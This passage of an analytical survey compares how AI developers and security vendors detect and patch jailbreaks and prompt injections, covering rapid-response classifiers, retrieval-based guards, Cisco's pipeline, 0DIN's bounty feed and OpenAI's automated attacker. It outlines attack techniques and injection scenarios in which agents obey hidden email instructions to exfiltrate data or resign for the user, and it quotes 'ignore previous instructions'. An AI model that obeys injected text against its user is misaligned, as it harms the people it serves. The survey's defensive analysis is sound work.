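Anthropic's case for its weapons safeguards assumes that misuse would be a long project, but the company says it is unsure of this. Its February 2026 risk report considers someone who gets a detailed plan from the model in one session and carries it out without further help. Anthropic thinks that people with months to spend would benefit much more from repeated advice. If that is wrong, it argues, the guard still blocks short requests, and many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Neither protection depends on fast updates. Anthropic does, however, have less confidence in its safeguards in this case.

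### Use in Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic adopted the method in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). This stricter set of protections is for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy for this level requires it to find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough that they do not meaningfully add to anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) cites *Rapid Response* as an important reason the company considers this feasible.

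The procedure uses proliferation, as in the benchmark, and aims to strengthen the guard within days to weeks. The choice of response depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, the quality of the answers it produces, what the fix costs, and how much the fix would inconvenience legitimate users. According to the accompanying safeguards report, an attack that reveals a fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defense, which could take weeks to months.

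Anthropic also ran a harder test of proliferation than the original benchmark. It split by date about 16,000 prompts that red teamers had written against an earlier guard. Training on variants of the first half cut the attack success rate on the second half from 11% to 0.53%. People had written these later attacks for their own purposes, whereas researchers designed the variants in the benchmark. However, the red teamers had not faced the retrained guard, so this test, like the benchmark, has no attacker who responds to the update. Some red teamers may also have kept using the same tricks, which would make the second half easier to block.

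The retraining increased false positives on advanced biology questions, which would hardly show up in tests on WildChat's filtered queries. Anthropic thinks it can reduce these false positives by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data. It also expects some future attacks to get around this kind of defense altogether.

The February 2026 risk report gives the first real-world results. Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak against the upgraded guard since May 2025. Bounty hunters and outside red teams had found some privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. But these private jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", and the report's description of rapid response no longer includes the estimate of one to ten days.

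Anthropic forecast that there would be such public jailbreaks on at most one day in five to ten. As far as it knows, the forecast has held, but this is little evidence of how fast its updates are, because with no known public jailbreaks, there was nothing for a fast update to cut short. In the earlier model, a long interval A made up for a window W that was longer than planned. Anthropic's knowledge is also incomplete. Its vendors found no universal jailbreaks in private forums and markets, which it says could mean either that none existed or that the vendors did not get into the right places.

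The benchmark's assumption is that operators can find successful jailbreaks by checking answers afterward, but according to the report, Anthropic has given this offline monitoring a lower priority because it did not find the results "actionable enough". The jailbreaks it describes fixing came from people who looked for them on its behalf. More than 100 hackers a month, on average, took part in its bounty program, using accounts that let Anthropic watch and train on their attempts. The program supplies the examples that rapid response needs, as long as the hackers find the same jailbreaks as the people Anthropic is worried about.

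### Later tests

Later studies changed the conditions of the test instead of repeating it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) retrains its guard on prompts that look unfamiliar, to avoid needing a confirmed example of an attack. When Ming and colleagues tested it on six attacks, it missed two and flagged only 20% to 60% of the new samples of the other four as unfamiliar. Detecting new attacks by their unfamiliarity therefore seems less reliable than the benchmark's error-free detection.

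Sangfor's system starts from at least thirty confirmed examples instead of one, and the human check makes its training data harder to poison. It also generates variants differently. A language model works out the rules by which a jailbreak rewrites a request, such as the old vocabulary and sentence order of classical Chinese, and applies them to plain requests that staff have already labeled harmful or harmless. Each variant inherits the label of the original request, and another check confirms that the label still fits, which should catch errors like the bomb that became a warning device.

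The resulting guard had F1 scores between 92 and 97 on attacks that Ming and colleagues reproduced from three published jailbreak methods and had not used in training. The finding that more variants are better did not always hold in their experiments. For the gambling threat, 2,740 selected samples gave a slightly higher score than all 4,000, and for role-play jailbreaks 2,235 did as well as 4,000. The selection favored samples that the current guard misclassified or classified with low confidence, but it had to include some easy ones, because leaving those out lowered the score by about nine points. Sangfor's system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it offers no evidence on attacks like Crescendo that unfold over a conversation.

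*DARWIN* (2026) comes closest to supplying the missing adaptive attacker. It continuously trains a guard on jailbreaks from an automated attacker that also keeps evolving. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks, more than any other guard compared. But those benchmarks are fixed, so the figure does not measure how often an attacker who kept adapting would get past the finished guard.

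## Defenses that store attacks and look them up

A defender can give a guard a collection of known attacks to consult instead of retraining its weights. The few-shot defense in the Rapid Response benchmark worked this way, and several research groups have since built systems around the idea.

### How a lookup works

The defender stores each observed attack together with its vector a from an embedding model. When a prompt with vector x arrives, the system computes the cosine similarity of the two,

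(x·a) / (|x| |a|),

which is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings and lower for unrelated ones. The system retrieves the few most similar entries and passes them with the prompt to a language model, which decides whether to block it.

Suppose the bookshop has stored the play in which a librarian reads out a novel's last page. A customer then asks for a radio sketch in which a lighthouse keeper reads the last chapter of a thriller to passing ships. The sketch shares few words with the play, but their similarity score is, say, 0.83, and no other entry scores above 0.4. The judging model receives the sketch and the play, along with a note that the play was a trick to get an ending, and blocks the sketch. This would work even if the shop had stored the play only a minute earlier, because the system searches the store for every prompt.

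A version that needs less compute has no judge and blocks any input similar enough to a stored attack. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes this design, in which the operator sets the similarity threshold according to how many false positives are acceptable. This design would probably also block harmless requests that resemble a stored attack, such as a customer asking for the lighthouse keeper to read out the weather forecast.

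### Retrieval-Augmented Defense

*Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the retrieved attacks to infer both the request hidden in a prompt and the jailbreak strategy around it. In the bookshop example, the hidden request is to learn how the thriller ends, and the strategy is to have a character read it aloud. Separating them helps because the strategy often looks innocent, as many people want radio sketches, and only the hidden request shows whether to refuse. *RePD* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2024) had already used stored jailbreak templates to take prompts apart in a similar way.

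Operators of Retrieval-Augmented Defense (RAD) can add a new strategy without training and adjust how strict the system is. They could tighten it when a new jailbreak appears and relax it once the store has entries for that jailbreak. Yang and colleagues report that RAD greatly weakens strong attacks while rejecting few harmless queries, and that it balances the two kinds of error, missed attacks and rejected harmless queries, well across a range of settings.

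It did less well in a test by the developers of a rival system. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Attack | Method | No defense | RAD | MEMBRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model keeps rewriting the request | 91.9 | 36.9 | 16.0 |
| PAP | Rewrites the request using persuasion techniques | 87.2 | 45.9 | 22.3 |
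| TAP | Explores many rewrites and drops the weak ones | 93.8 | 30.0 | 8.2 |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in code, a table or a text to complete | 76.9 | 11.3 | 0.3 |
| FlipAttack | Reverses letters or word order | 81.3 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Builds its own library of strategies that have worked | 88.4 | 60.6 | 20.5 |

RAD refused 3% to 4% of harmless prompts and MEMBRANE 3% to 6%. The stores were built from only 80 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, so RAD might do better with a larger store. It did best against ReNeLLM, which reuses a few templates, and worst against AutoDAN-Turbo, which mixes many strategies.

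MEMBRANE differs from RAD mainly in what it stores. Each MEMBRANE entry describes an attack strategy, the conditions for blocking it, and similar requests that the guard should allow. Before the guard decides, another model call discards retrieved entries that don't apply to the prompt.

### What new entries add

Choi and colleagues also measured how much MEMBRANE gains by learning while in use. They built a store from five of the six attacks, then sent the guard a stream of 320 prompts using the sixth attack and 320 harmless counterparts. The guard had to decide on each prompt before learning from it. By the end of the stream, FlipAttack's success rate was 0.7%, compared with 15.0% for the same store without updates. With updates, PAP's success rate fell from 46.6% to 27.0%, but PAIR's barely changed, from 17.2% to 16.4%. In a similar test with requests meant for agents, PAP's success rate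 fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

Learning is easier in the experiment than in production, because every attack comes with a harmless counterpart from which MEMBRANE can learn what to allow, and real attackers don't supply one. The figures also measure the guard at the end of the stream, after many attacks had got through.

*GuardrailAgent* also detects attacks that repeat a template better than attacks that vary. When it started with an empty store, its detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. It soon caught nearly all attacks built on fixed templates, but did much worse on PAIR and TAP, which reword every prompt. It stores an attack when a check on the model's answer catches one that the check on the prompt missed. In a separate test on jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, the answer check caught only 16% of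 those the prompt check had missed, so the other 84% would not have been added to the store.

### Storing refusals

A lookup can also work without a separate guard. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores harmful requests together with refusals. It puts the pairs most similar to the user's prompt, usually four, in front of that prompt, so the protected model sees examples of how to refuse. The store starts with 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests. For each new attack, the defender adds 100 examples, with refusals written by a model.

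Averaged over three small open-weight models, this method cut the success rate of ReNeLLM from 58.3% to 9.7% and that of Skeleton Key from 53.4% to 20.4%. The success rate of an attack that translates the request into Marathi fell from 13.3% to zero. Even with only 8 to 16 examples of ReNeLLM or Skeleton Key in a store of up to 50,000, nearly everything the system retrieved for those attacks was of the right kind. So most of the Skeleton Key prompts that still worked probably did so even though the model had relevant refusals in its context.

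The evaluation has gaps. The starting figures are for models with no defense, so the original 50,000 entries may account for part of the improvement. Chen, Wei and colleagues checked for side effects with programming, math and exam questions, which hardly resemble attacks and so are unlikely to reveal false refusals. They argue that frequent fine-tuning is expensive and can make a model forget earlier training, but they did not test a fine-tuned guard on the same prompts.

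### Sentra-Guard

Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues (2025), in *Sentra-Guard*, combine the lookup with two classifiers. Their system translates the prompt into English and calculates a score

S = w₁C + w₂R + w₃Z,

where C comes from a classifier trained on jailbreaks, R from the prompt's similarity to stored harmful and harmless prompts, Z from a general-purpose classifier without such training, and the w's are weights. It blocks the prompt if S reaches a threshold, and sends borderline cases to a human reviewer. If the reviewer confirms an attack, it goes into the store.

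Sentra-Guard's reported accuracy and speed deserve little weight until someone explains several discrepancies in the paper. The system reportedly missed one of 24,145 attacks, but the test set was supposed to be 15% of a dataset of about 28,000 prompts, or about 4,200. The paper also describes a second dataset both as training material and as reserved for testing. The reported time is 47 milliseconds per prompt, but the general-purpose classifier takes 385 milliseconds when run alone, so a system that waits for its score could hardly finish in 47.

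### Turning successful attacks into rules

The system in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) stores rules instead of examples. After the librarian play succeeded, it might write a rule against revealing an ending when a character reads a book aloud. The rule describes the trick without naming the novel, so it also covers other novels.

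For each prompt, one model call identifies the type of trick, and the system retrieves up to two matching rules. Another call decides whether to refuse, and the protected model then answers according to that decision. A judge scores the answer from 1 to 10 for harmfulness. If the score is at least 7 and the prompt used a trick, the system writes a new rule. The user receives the answer whatever its score, so the first attack succeeds. An operator who trusted the judge could block high-scoring answers, but every user would then have to wait for the score.

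Hu and Hooi started with no rules and sent attacks in batches of 20. On Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the success rates of all four attack types fell to nearly zero after the first batch. On Qwen2.5-7B, an attack that disguises requests as code succeeded 1.4% of the time over the whole stream, compared with 57% without the defense. However, each stream contained only one type of attack, so every new prompt used a trick the system had probably just seen.

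Much of the protection may also come from examining each request more carefully. AegisLLM, which uses several model calls but stores nothing between requests, held the success rates of the same four attacks to between 1% and 4% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.4% to 3.5% for Hu and Hooi's system. Their system did need its memory, since attacks succeeded much more often when they switched off rule-writing.

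In Hu and Hooi's tests, refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, rose from 3.6% with no rules to 9.6% with rules from all four attack types. This contradicts their claim that the growing memory does not increase wrong refusals. They attribute the errors to the model call that mistakes such questions for attacks. That explains how the errors arise, but the same mistakes added no refusals while the memory was empty, because there were no rules to apply. They also report that the system withstood an attack designed to evade its rules, but give no figures for it.

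### Delay, false matches and unfamiliar attacks

Most of these systems make users wait. Hu and Hooi's system requires about three times as many model calls as an unprotected model and takes 43% longer. MEMBRANE needs two calls per prompt before the protected model can start. Without the call that discards irrelevant entries, it takes about 2.4 seconds and is slightly less accurate. *GuardrailAgent* takes 6.8 seconds on the prompt and another 3.6 on the answer. It costs $0.006 to $0.009 per query, or $6,000 to $9,000 a day for a service with a million daily queries.

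As a store grows, more harmless prompts will resemble something in it. Sentra-Guard, for instance, flagged questions about a "bomb calorimeter", a laboratory device for measuring heat. Storing harmless examples too helps the judge tell such prompts from attacks. When Choi and colleagues removed MEMBRANE's method of learning from pairs of harmful and harmless requests, the share of harmless prompts it refused rose from 3.5% to 15.3%. Two earlier memory-based guards for agents, which stored no such pairs, refused between 28% and 53% of harmless tasks. *AgentAntibody* (2026), a defense against prompt injection, lets users mark a blocked action as a false positive and then revises the entry responsible.

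A small store can provide much of the benefit of a larger one. MEMBRANE holds at most 200 entries and rejects near-duplicates. A store built from 80 harmful requests and their counterparts raised its F1 score by 33 points, and about 20 of those points came from the first seven pairs. Some systems also wait before using new entries. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a detector that excludes new samples from its searches until they qualify for long-term storage, which reduces the risk from corrupted entries but makes the detector slower to adapt to new attacks.

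Ming and colleagues raise the main objection to lookup defenses, which is that somebody must encounter an attack before the system can store it, and that stored attacks help little against variants. The first part need not apply to published attacks, since GuardrailAgent also takes strategies from research papers. How much stored attacks help against variants depends on what the defender stores. When Choi and colleagues built MEMBRANE's store from one attack and tested it on another, its F1 score was 87% of its score on the first. But when they left PAP out and built the store from the other five attacks, MEMBRANE let through nearly half of PAP's harmful requests.

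Attackers can also reword a prompt until it no longer resembles any entry. The GuardrailAgent paper tested this by repeatedly replacing words with synonyms. More prompts got past the search for similar attacks, but the check against stored strategies caught enough of them that overall detection did not fall. An attacker who tried to evade both checks at once might do better.

### How much time a lookup saves

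Updating a store is much faster than fine-tuning. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a content filter built at Meta that retrieves both safe and unsafe examples. It reports that changes to the filter's library take effect within minutes to hours, while retraining a model usually takes days to weeks. Hasan and colleagues report that adding an entry to Sentra-Guard takes less than two minutes once a reviewer has confirmed the attack, while retraining its classifier takes two to four hours.

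A new entry should also be easier to test than a retrained guard, because it affects only the prompts that retrieve it. If it causes problems, the operator can delete it and keep the others.

If a lookup defense could store the confirmed examples directly and work equally well, it would cut Sangfor's 16-hour update cycle to roughly 2 hours. In the earlier model, with a new threat every four days and no delay in noticing it, the share of time with at least one threat open would fall from about 15% to 2%. If each threat first went unnoticed for a week, the share would fall only from about 85% to 83%.

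## Cisco's threat intelligence pipeline for prompt attacks

Most of the research systems described so far start with a known attack. A company that sells a guard must find attacks, decide which ones deserve its staff's time, and release each fix without disrupting its customers. Cisco's AI Defense guards other companies' AI applications. Swanda and colleagues describe how Cisco updates it, from the first report of an attack to the release of a fix.

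### Collecting and ranking reports

Every night, a program collects the past 24 hours' arXiv papers on AI, security and computational linguistics, along with new posts on security blogs, entries in vulnerability databases and material from threat intelligence vendors. Analysts can add other sources by hand, and Cisco's researchers contribute attacks they have found. The program removes duplicates, extracts the text and scores each item.

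The score relies on a list of priorities that Cisco reviews regularly. The list rates models by how likely attackers are to target them, and attack techniques by how common and how damaging they are. Indirect prompt injection rates high on both counts. Staff can also add temporary priorities for 30, 60 or 90 days. The formula is

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3.

- T is the average priority of the techniques that the item describes.
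- M is the average priority of the models or applications affected.
- S is the credibility of the source.
- E is ease of implementation. It combines how vulnerable models are and how likely attackers are to use the attack, whether a signature could detect it, and whether data or code for reproducing it is available.

The weights add up to 3, so P is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 5. An item with T = 5, M = 4, S = 3 and E = 4 scores (5 + 2 + 3 + 2)/3 = 4.0. Items above a threshold go to an analyst, and the rest go into an archive.

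Swanda and colleagues give T full weight because they consider the technique a better sign of an immediate threat than the target or the difficulty. They don't explain why the source's credibility counts just as much. Preprints get a low S because they aren't peer-reviewed and some are purely theoretical. If the item above came from a preprint with S = 1, its score would fall to 3.3, and with S = 5 it would rise to 4.7. A threshold of 3.5, for example, would send the preprint to the archive even though it describes the same attack.

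New techniques have a further disadvantage because a technique that isn't on the priority list gets the lowest score. If that score is 1, a preprint about an unfamiliar trick that works easily on leading models would score (1 + 2 + 1 + 2)/3 = 2.0. The formula therefore favors attacks that resemble those Cisco already prioritizes, even though the system is meant to catch new ones early. An analyst who happens to notice the preprint can still add it by hand.

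Testing a published jailbreak also seems better than relying on the reputation of whoever reported it, since anyone with access to a model can run the test, often in minutes. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, the scoring method of a Mozilla bounty program, relies on such tests and ignores who reported the attack.

### From a report to a rule

When an analyst takes up an item, a language model drafts a report on how the attack works, which models it affects, and how Cisco might detect it. The analyst checks the draft against the original source, looks for harmless prompts that a defense might block by mistake, and checks whether existing defenses cover the attack.

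If the attack has a recognizable form, the analyst writes a signature in YARA, a tool that security companies originally used to identify malware. A YARA rule lists patterns and a logical condition for combining them. In the bookshop example, a rule might block any prompt that contains "last page" or "final chapter" and also "reads aloud" or "recites". This would stop the librarian's play and the same play with a bookbinder. It would miss a prompt in which a character hums the ending in code, and would wrongly block a customer's question about whether an audiobook's narrator recites the final chapter in French.

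People write the rules, with software suggesting patterns. Swanda had applied YARA to prompts in an earlier open-source project called Vigil. The rules work best against attacks that reuse a template.

For attacks that vary more, Cisco retrains its guard models. Its staff write a small program that carries out the new technique, and a larger system runs it on a list of harmful requests, sometimes spreading an attack over several turns of conversation. This resembles proliferation, except that Cisco can start from a description in a paper, while Sangfor's system needs at least thirty examples. The generated attacks may differ from real ones, and Swanda and colleagues don't report testing a guard trained on them against real attacks.

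### Fast rules and slow models

Cisco first runs each new set of rules on every prompt in its database, and staff inspect where the results differ from the previous set's. Next, Cisco runs the complete guard, including the new rules, on a large collection of prompts. This is quick because the guard's models haven't changed, so Cisco can reuse their earlier scores for those prompts. Finally, Cisco releases the rules to customers gradually, sometimes after a shadow deployment.

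The database contains public datasets, attacks generated by Cisco and, where customers allow it, customers' prompts. Several language models, human reviewers and the existing signatures all contribute labels, because a guard trained on labels from a single tool would be unlikely to outperform that tool. Human reviewers concentrate on borderline cases and on prompts that the guard flagged in customers' traffic. Cisco's tests are less reliable for customers who keep their prompts private. For example, a hospital's questions about lethal doses may not resemble anything in the database. McAfee had a similar problem in 2010, when its tests did not reflect its customers' computers.

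Cisco allows several days to weeks to test a new guard model and release it gradually. It first installs the model alongside the current version in a test environment and runs it on a selected set of prompts. Threat analysts and the model's developers then review the differences between the two versions. If the new model makes systematic mistakes, they correct them with signatures, which are also used to compensate for gaps in the models during retraining.

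Cisco then runs the new version in shadow deployment and compares it with the old version on false positive rate, the share of attacks caught and the share of all prompts flagged. If Cisco cannot see customers' prompts, it uses synthetic or stored ones. Customers begin to move to the new version only after this comparison.

The fast route helps more when rules can stop a larger share of attacks. Suppose, in the earlier model, that a new attack appears every four days and takes three days to close with a rule or fourteen with a new guard model. At least one attack would be open 53% of the time if rules could stop every attack, and 97% of the time if they could stop none. If rules could stop half, the average exposure window would be 8.5 days, and at least one attack would be open 88% of the time. A defender facing mostly reworded attacks would therefore gain little from releasing rules faster.

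### Versions that never change

Each version of the guard combines rules, models and the logic that turns their results into a verdict, and Cisco never modifies a version after releasing it. Several versions can run side by side, and a router sends each customer's requests to the right one. Cisco releases an update by adding a new version and gradually moving customers to it, and undoes the update by moving them back to the old one.

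A fixed version of the guard gives the same prompt the same verdict every time, so staff can reproduce a wrong verdict. Engineers can also repair the surrounding software without repeating the guard's long accuracy tests, because their repairs cannot change its verdicts.

Swanda and colleagues designed this system with accidents like McAfee's and CrowdStrike's in mind. They also cite a 2012 accident in which antivirus software from the security company Sophos wrongly flagged its own updater as malware and quarantined it, blocking the download of new signatures. Cisco avoids this problem by keeping the old version running, so it can switch back even if the new version has stopped working.

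As with CrowdStrike's staged releases, customers who migrate last stay exposed longest. Swanda and colleagues don't report how long a typical migration takes.

### How quickly Cisco responds

In one example from a Cisco blog post, researchers posted a jailbreak called the Sandwich attack on arXiv on April 9, and Cisco had added detection logic for it by April 12. *Sandwich attack* (2024) explains that the attacker asks five questions in different languages for which models have little training data, and hides the harmful question in the middle.

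Three days is fast, but the example is old and may not describe Cisco's own work. The attack dates from April 2024, and Cisco launched AI Defense in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The product uses technology from the startup Robust Intelligence, which Cisco acquired in September 2024, as TechTarget reports. The startup probably did the work, since the attack came before the acquisition.

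The three days also start at publication, not when the attack first worked, so they cover only part of the time models were exposed. Cisco doesn't report how many Sandwich attacks the new logic caught. On April 26, 17 days after publication, the attack still worked when the team tested a customer's models, perhaps because no guard was protecting them. Cisco's researchers later developed a modified version that they could combine with other techniques. Attackers could presumably do the same, and a rule written for the original attack might not stop their version.

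The example also shows the risk of distrusting preprints. The formula gives lower scores to preprints, but the Sandwich attack came from one and worked well enough for Cisco to use in its own tests.

Swanda and colleagues report no measured time from discovery to protection for any attack. They also don't report detection rates, false positive rates, how many attacks Cisco processes, or how long items wait for an analyst. They write that use by enterprise customers has "validated the platform's effectiveness", but present no data for this. All six authors work for Cisco, which sells the product.

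Their description of the procedures deserves more trust than their claims about results, because it is specific and much of it follows established practice at antivirus companies. They also admit weaknesses that marketing material would usually omit, including that attackers can get past every current detection system under some conditions. The design at least seems to have lasted, since Cisco (2026) was still presenting the same pipeline at its customer conference the next year.

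### Update dates at other companies

Several other guard providers publish release notes, which show how often they update their guards but not how long a particular attack worked before an update blocked it.

Google's guard, Model Armor, lets customers choose between "Latest", which gets new filters first, and "Stable", which gets them later. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, version 3, with a new model for detecting prompt injections and jailbreaks, became available under Latest on May 25, 2026. Google planned to move Stable customers to it on August 31, but postponed the change and moved those in most regions on September 18, nearly four months after the Latest release.

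Some customers can wait even longer. Google gives them 90 days to leave an outdated version, according to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*, so anyone who had chosen version 1 or 2 by number could keep it until December 17 in most regions. Unlike Cisco, Google also changes versions after releasing them. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history*, Google released version 4 in September and updated it on November 12 with changes that catch more jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections.

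CrowdStrike updated its detector for malicious prompts twice in March 2026, and customers received both updates automatically. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the first update reduced false positives on prompts containing words such as "ignore", which also appear in many prompt injections. It also improved detection of attacks disguised with emojis, invisible spaces, or slashes and dashes between the parts. Lapine (2026) announced the second update 24 days later, which used several models together to evaluate each prompt.

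Disguises of this kind were already known. Swanda and colleagues had cited 2025 experiments in which inserted characters got up to 100% of attacks past well-known guards. CrowdStrike doesn't state how well its detector handled them before the update, so the delay could have been anywhere from days to most of a year. The guard provider Lakera also says it repeatedly retrains on new attack variants and customer feedback, but it doesn't give response times either.

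### 0DIN's bounty and feed

Cisco's nightly collection mostly finds attacks that are already published, while Mozilla's 0DIN pays hackers for unpublished ones. Its bounties generally range from $500 to $15,000, but 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists only $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards. The hacker first sends a summary, and 0DIN replies within three working days to say whether the attack qualifies. It then tries to confirm the full report within two weeks. After agreeing on terms with the hacker, it tries to notify the company whose model is affected.

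Confirmed attacks go into a feed. Paying subscribers get sample prompts and answers, while free users get little more than a summary and test files for checking their own models. According to 0DIN, the feed also includes signatures that combine keywords, similarity in meaning and a language model's judgment, so they should be harder to evade by rewording than YARA rules.

Two weeks of checking is slower than Cisco's three days, but a subscriber may still be able to block the attack before most attackers learn of it. This advantage disappears if someone else finds the same attack independently. That must happen fairly often, because 0DIN has detailed rules for splitting a bounty when several hackers report the same one.

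0DIN publishes a jailbreak only when it judges that the attack no longer has much effect on mainstream models. Its *Public Disclosures* lists 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, and 0DIN promises customers "hundreds of days of early access". The number of hidden reports is weak evidence of how many jailbreaks still work, because 0DIN sells access to those reports and decides alone when to publish them. If the hidden jailbreaks do still work, model developers are slow to fix them.

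In *SusFactor*, Silverstein, Golub and colleagues tested what the feed adds to a guard. They trained a small classifier on about 69,000 prompts, including 3,426 attacks (5%) from the feed. It missed 12.1% of a public set of 338 jailbreaks, while an otherwise identical classifier trained without the feed missed 77.5%.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the classifier without the feed was far less strict. It blocked one of 100 harmless prompts, while the classifier with the feed blocked nine. A measure that doesn't depend on strictness still shows a large gain. With the feed, the classifier scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 95% of the time, compared with 73% without it.

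Silverstein and colleagues, who work for 0DIN, overstate how well their results support the conclusion that human hackers supply something synthetic data cannot. Adding the feed helped most against attacks that append a string of gibberish, which software produces by trial and error. Without the feed, the classifier missed between 85% and 96% of these. On PAIR, whose rewritten requests read like ordinary English, the miss rate was 31.9% without the feed and 11.6% with it. The feed contains some gibberish attacks, so a defender might have achieved much of the improvement by generating more of them. The researchers also trained each classifier only once.

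0DIN plans to retrain the classifier monthly or quarterly, so its signatures would have to catch new attacks in the meantime. The classifier also doesn't cover indirect prompt injection, one of Cisco's high priorities. Silverstein and colleagues plan to fix that gap first by training the classifier on examples of attacks hidden in documents and tool results.

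## OpenAI's update loop against prompt injection in browser agents

In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. The company promised systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly, but Fortune (2025) reported the same month that one user had already exploited the agent with a web page whose buttons secretly copied text to the clipboard. Unlike Cisco and 0DIN, which mostly collect attacks that outsiders have found, OpenAI trained a language model to find new attacks and uses those attacks to retrain the agent.

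### The user as victim

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot types the attack into it, so the provider can record the attack and ban the account. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who may never contact the provider. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) describe this in *The Promptware Kill Chain* as a change in the user's role from attacker to victim. They add that one poisoned page can compromise every user whose agent reads it, so the attacker can reach more victims without more work.

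Suppose the bookshop has an agent that reads its email. Someone posing as a publisher sends a catalog with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the customer list to an outside address. The owner asked only for a summary of the catalog and gets one. If the hidden text also includes an instruction not to mention the forwarding, the owner has no reason to report anything.

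The provider's model reads the catalog, but the provider's staff may never see it because it sits in a private mailbox. Public pages can be just as hard to examine. A site can show the injection only to AI agents, much as phishing sites hide from security companies' crawlers, or remove it after the attack, so an analyst who opens the page later would find nothing wrong.

The theft also takes only one action, so n is 1 in the earlier condition for a fix to come in time, W < n/r. An update will therefore hardly ever save the first victim, but it can still protect people whose agents haven't read the email or page yet. As with phishing, the exposure window mainly determines how many people the attack reaches.

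### An attacker built by the defender

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model that the company trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many approaches and the training strengthens those that succeed. The attacker writes a candidate injection, such as an email. A simulator then returns the reasoning and actions that the browser agent would produce if it encountered that email. The attacker revises the email and reruns the simulation several times before settling on a final version.

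Reinforcement learning suits this task because an attack on an agent may take many steps, and only the final result shows whether it worked. OpenAI also expects the attacker to improve as the underlying models improve and as the company uses more computing power for the search. Human attackers also learn by trial and error, but they can't see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI keeps private, so they may not know why an attack failed.

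In one example, the attacker puts an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email, treats its instructions as authoritative, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attackers only got an agent to produce a particular phrase or make a single wrong tool call. This attacker can lead an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps.

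When the attacker finds a new class of injection that works, OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to ignore the injected instructions and carry on with the user's task. Training focuses on the attacks that still succeed. OpenAI changes the model itself, whereas Sangfor and Cisco update a guard around the model. Unlike proliferation, the loop doesn't need an observed attack to start from.

OpenAI also uses the records of successful attacks to find where to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it gives the model, and other safeguards. If the company sees outsiders using a new technique, its staff can imitate it inside the loop and adjust the defenses in the same way. By December 22, 2025, all Atlas users had received an agent trained against attacks the automated attacker had found.

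### What finding attacks first could achieve

An attack that OpenAI finds and fixes before any outsider uses it has no exposure window at all. Suppose the company gets to a fraction p of attacks first. Only the others are ever open to attackers, so in the earlier model the share of time with at least one attack open becomes

1 − e^(−(1−p)W/A).

If a new attack appears every ten days and the window is twenty days, the agent is vulnerable 86% of the time when p is 0, 63% when p is 0.5, and 18% when p is 0.9. Finding nine in ten attacks first would therefore help as much as closing every attack ten times faster.

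OpenAI doesn't report p. It says its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports, but p depends on what share of outsiders' attacks the automated attacker finds before outsiders use them. The automated attacker could discover hundreds of new strategies and still miss the ones criminals prefer. OpenAI could estimate p by checking each new outside report against its own earlier findings.

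OpenAI's account of the loop contains no other measurements either, such as success rates from before and after the update, a count of attacks, the time from discovery to release or a false positive rate. For an agent, a false positive could mean ignoring text that the user wanted it to follow, such as a colleague's directions in a shared document.

*OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of a company post, reports that outside testers found a way to remotely control the session of an OpenAI agent that predated Atlas and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of being told about them. But the testers had combined conventional software vulnerabilities with weaknesses in the AI, so the fix may have been an ordinary software patch, which takes much less time than retraining a model.

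Even with the loop, OpenAI considers prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It says the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult, and it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Google faces the same problem with AI that reads users' email and documents, and Gavish (2026) likewise writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

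### Injections on the public web

The automated attacker shows what an injection could do, but not what people outside the company are trying. Two studies looked for real injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". Fewer than half of the 27,860 matches were real injections, and many of the others came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. The real injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses searched.

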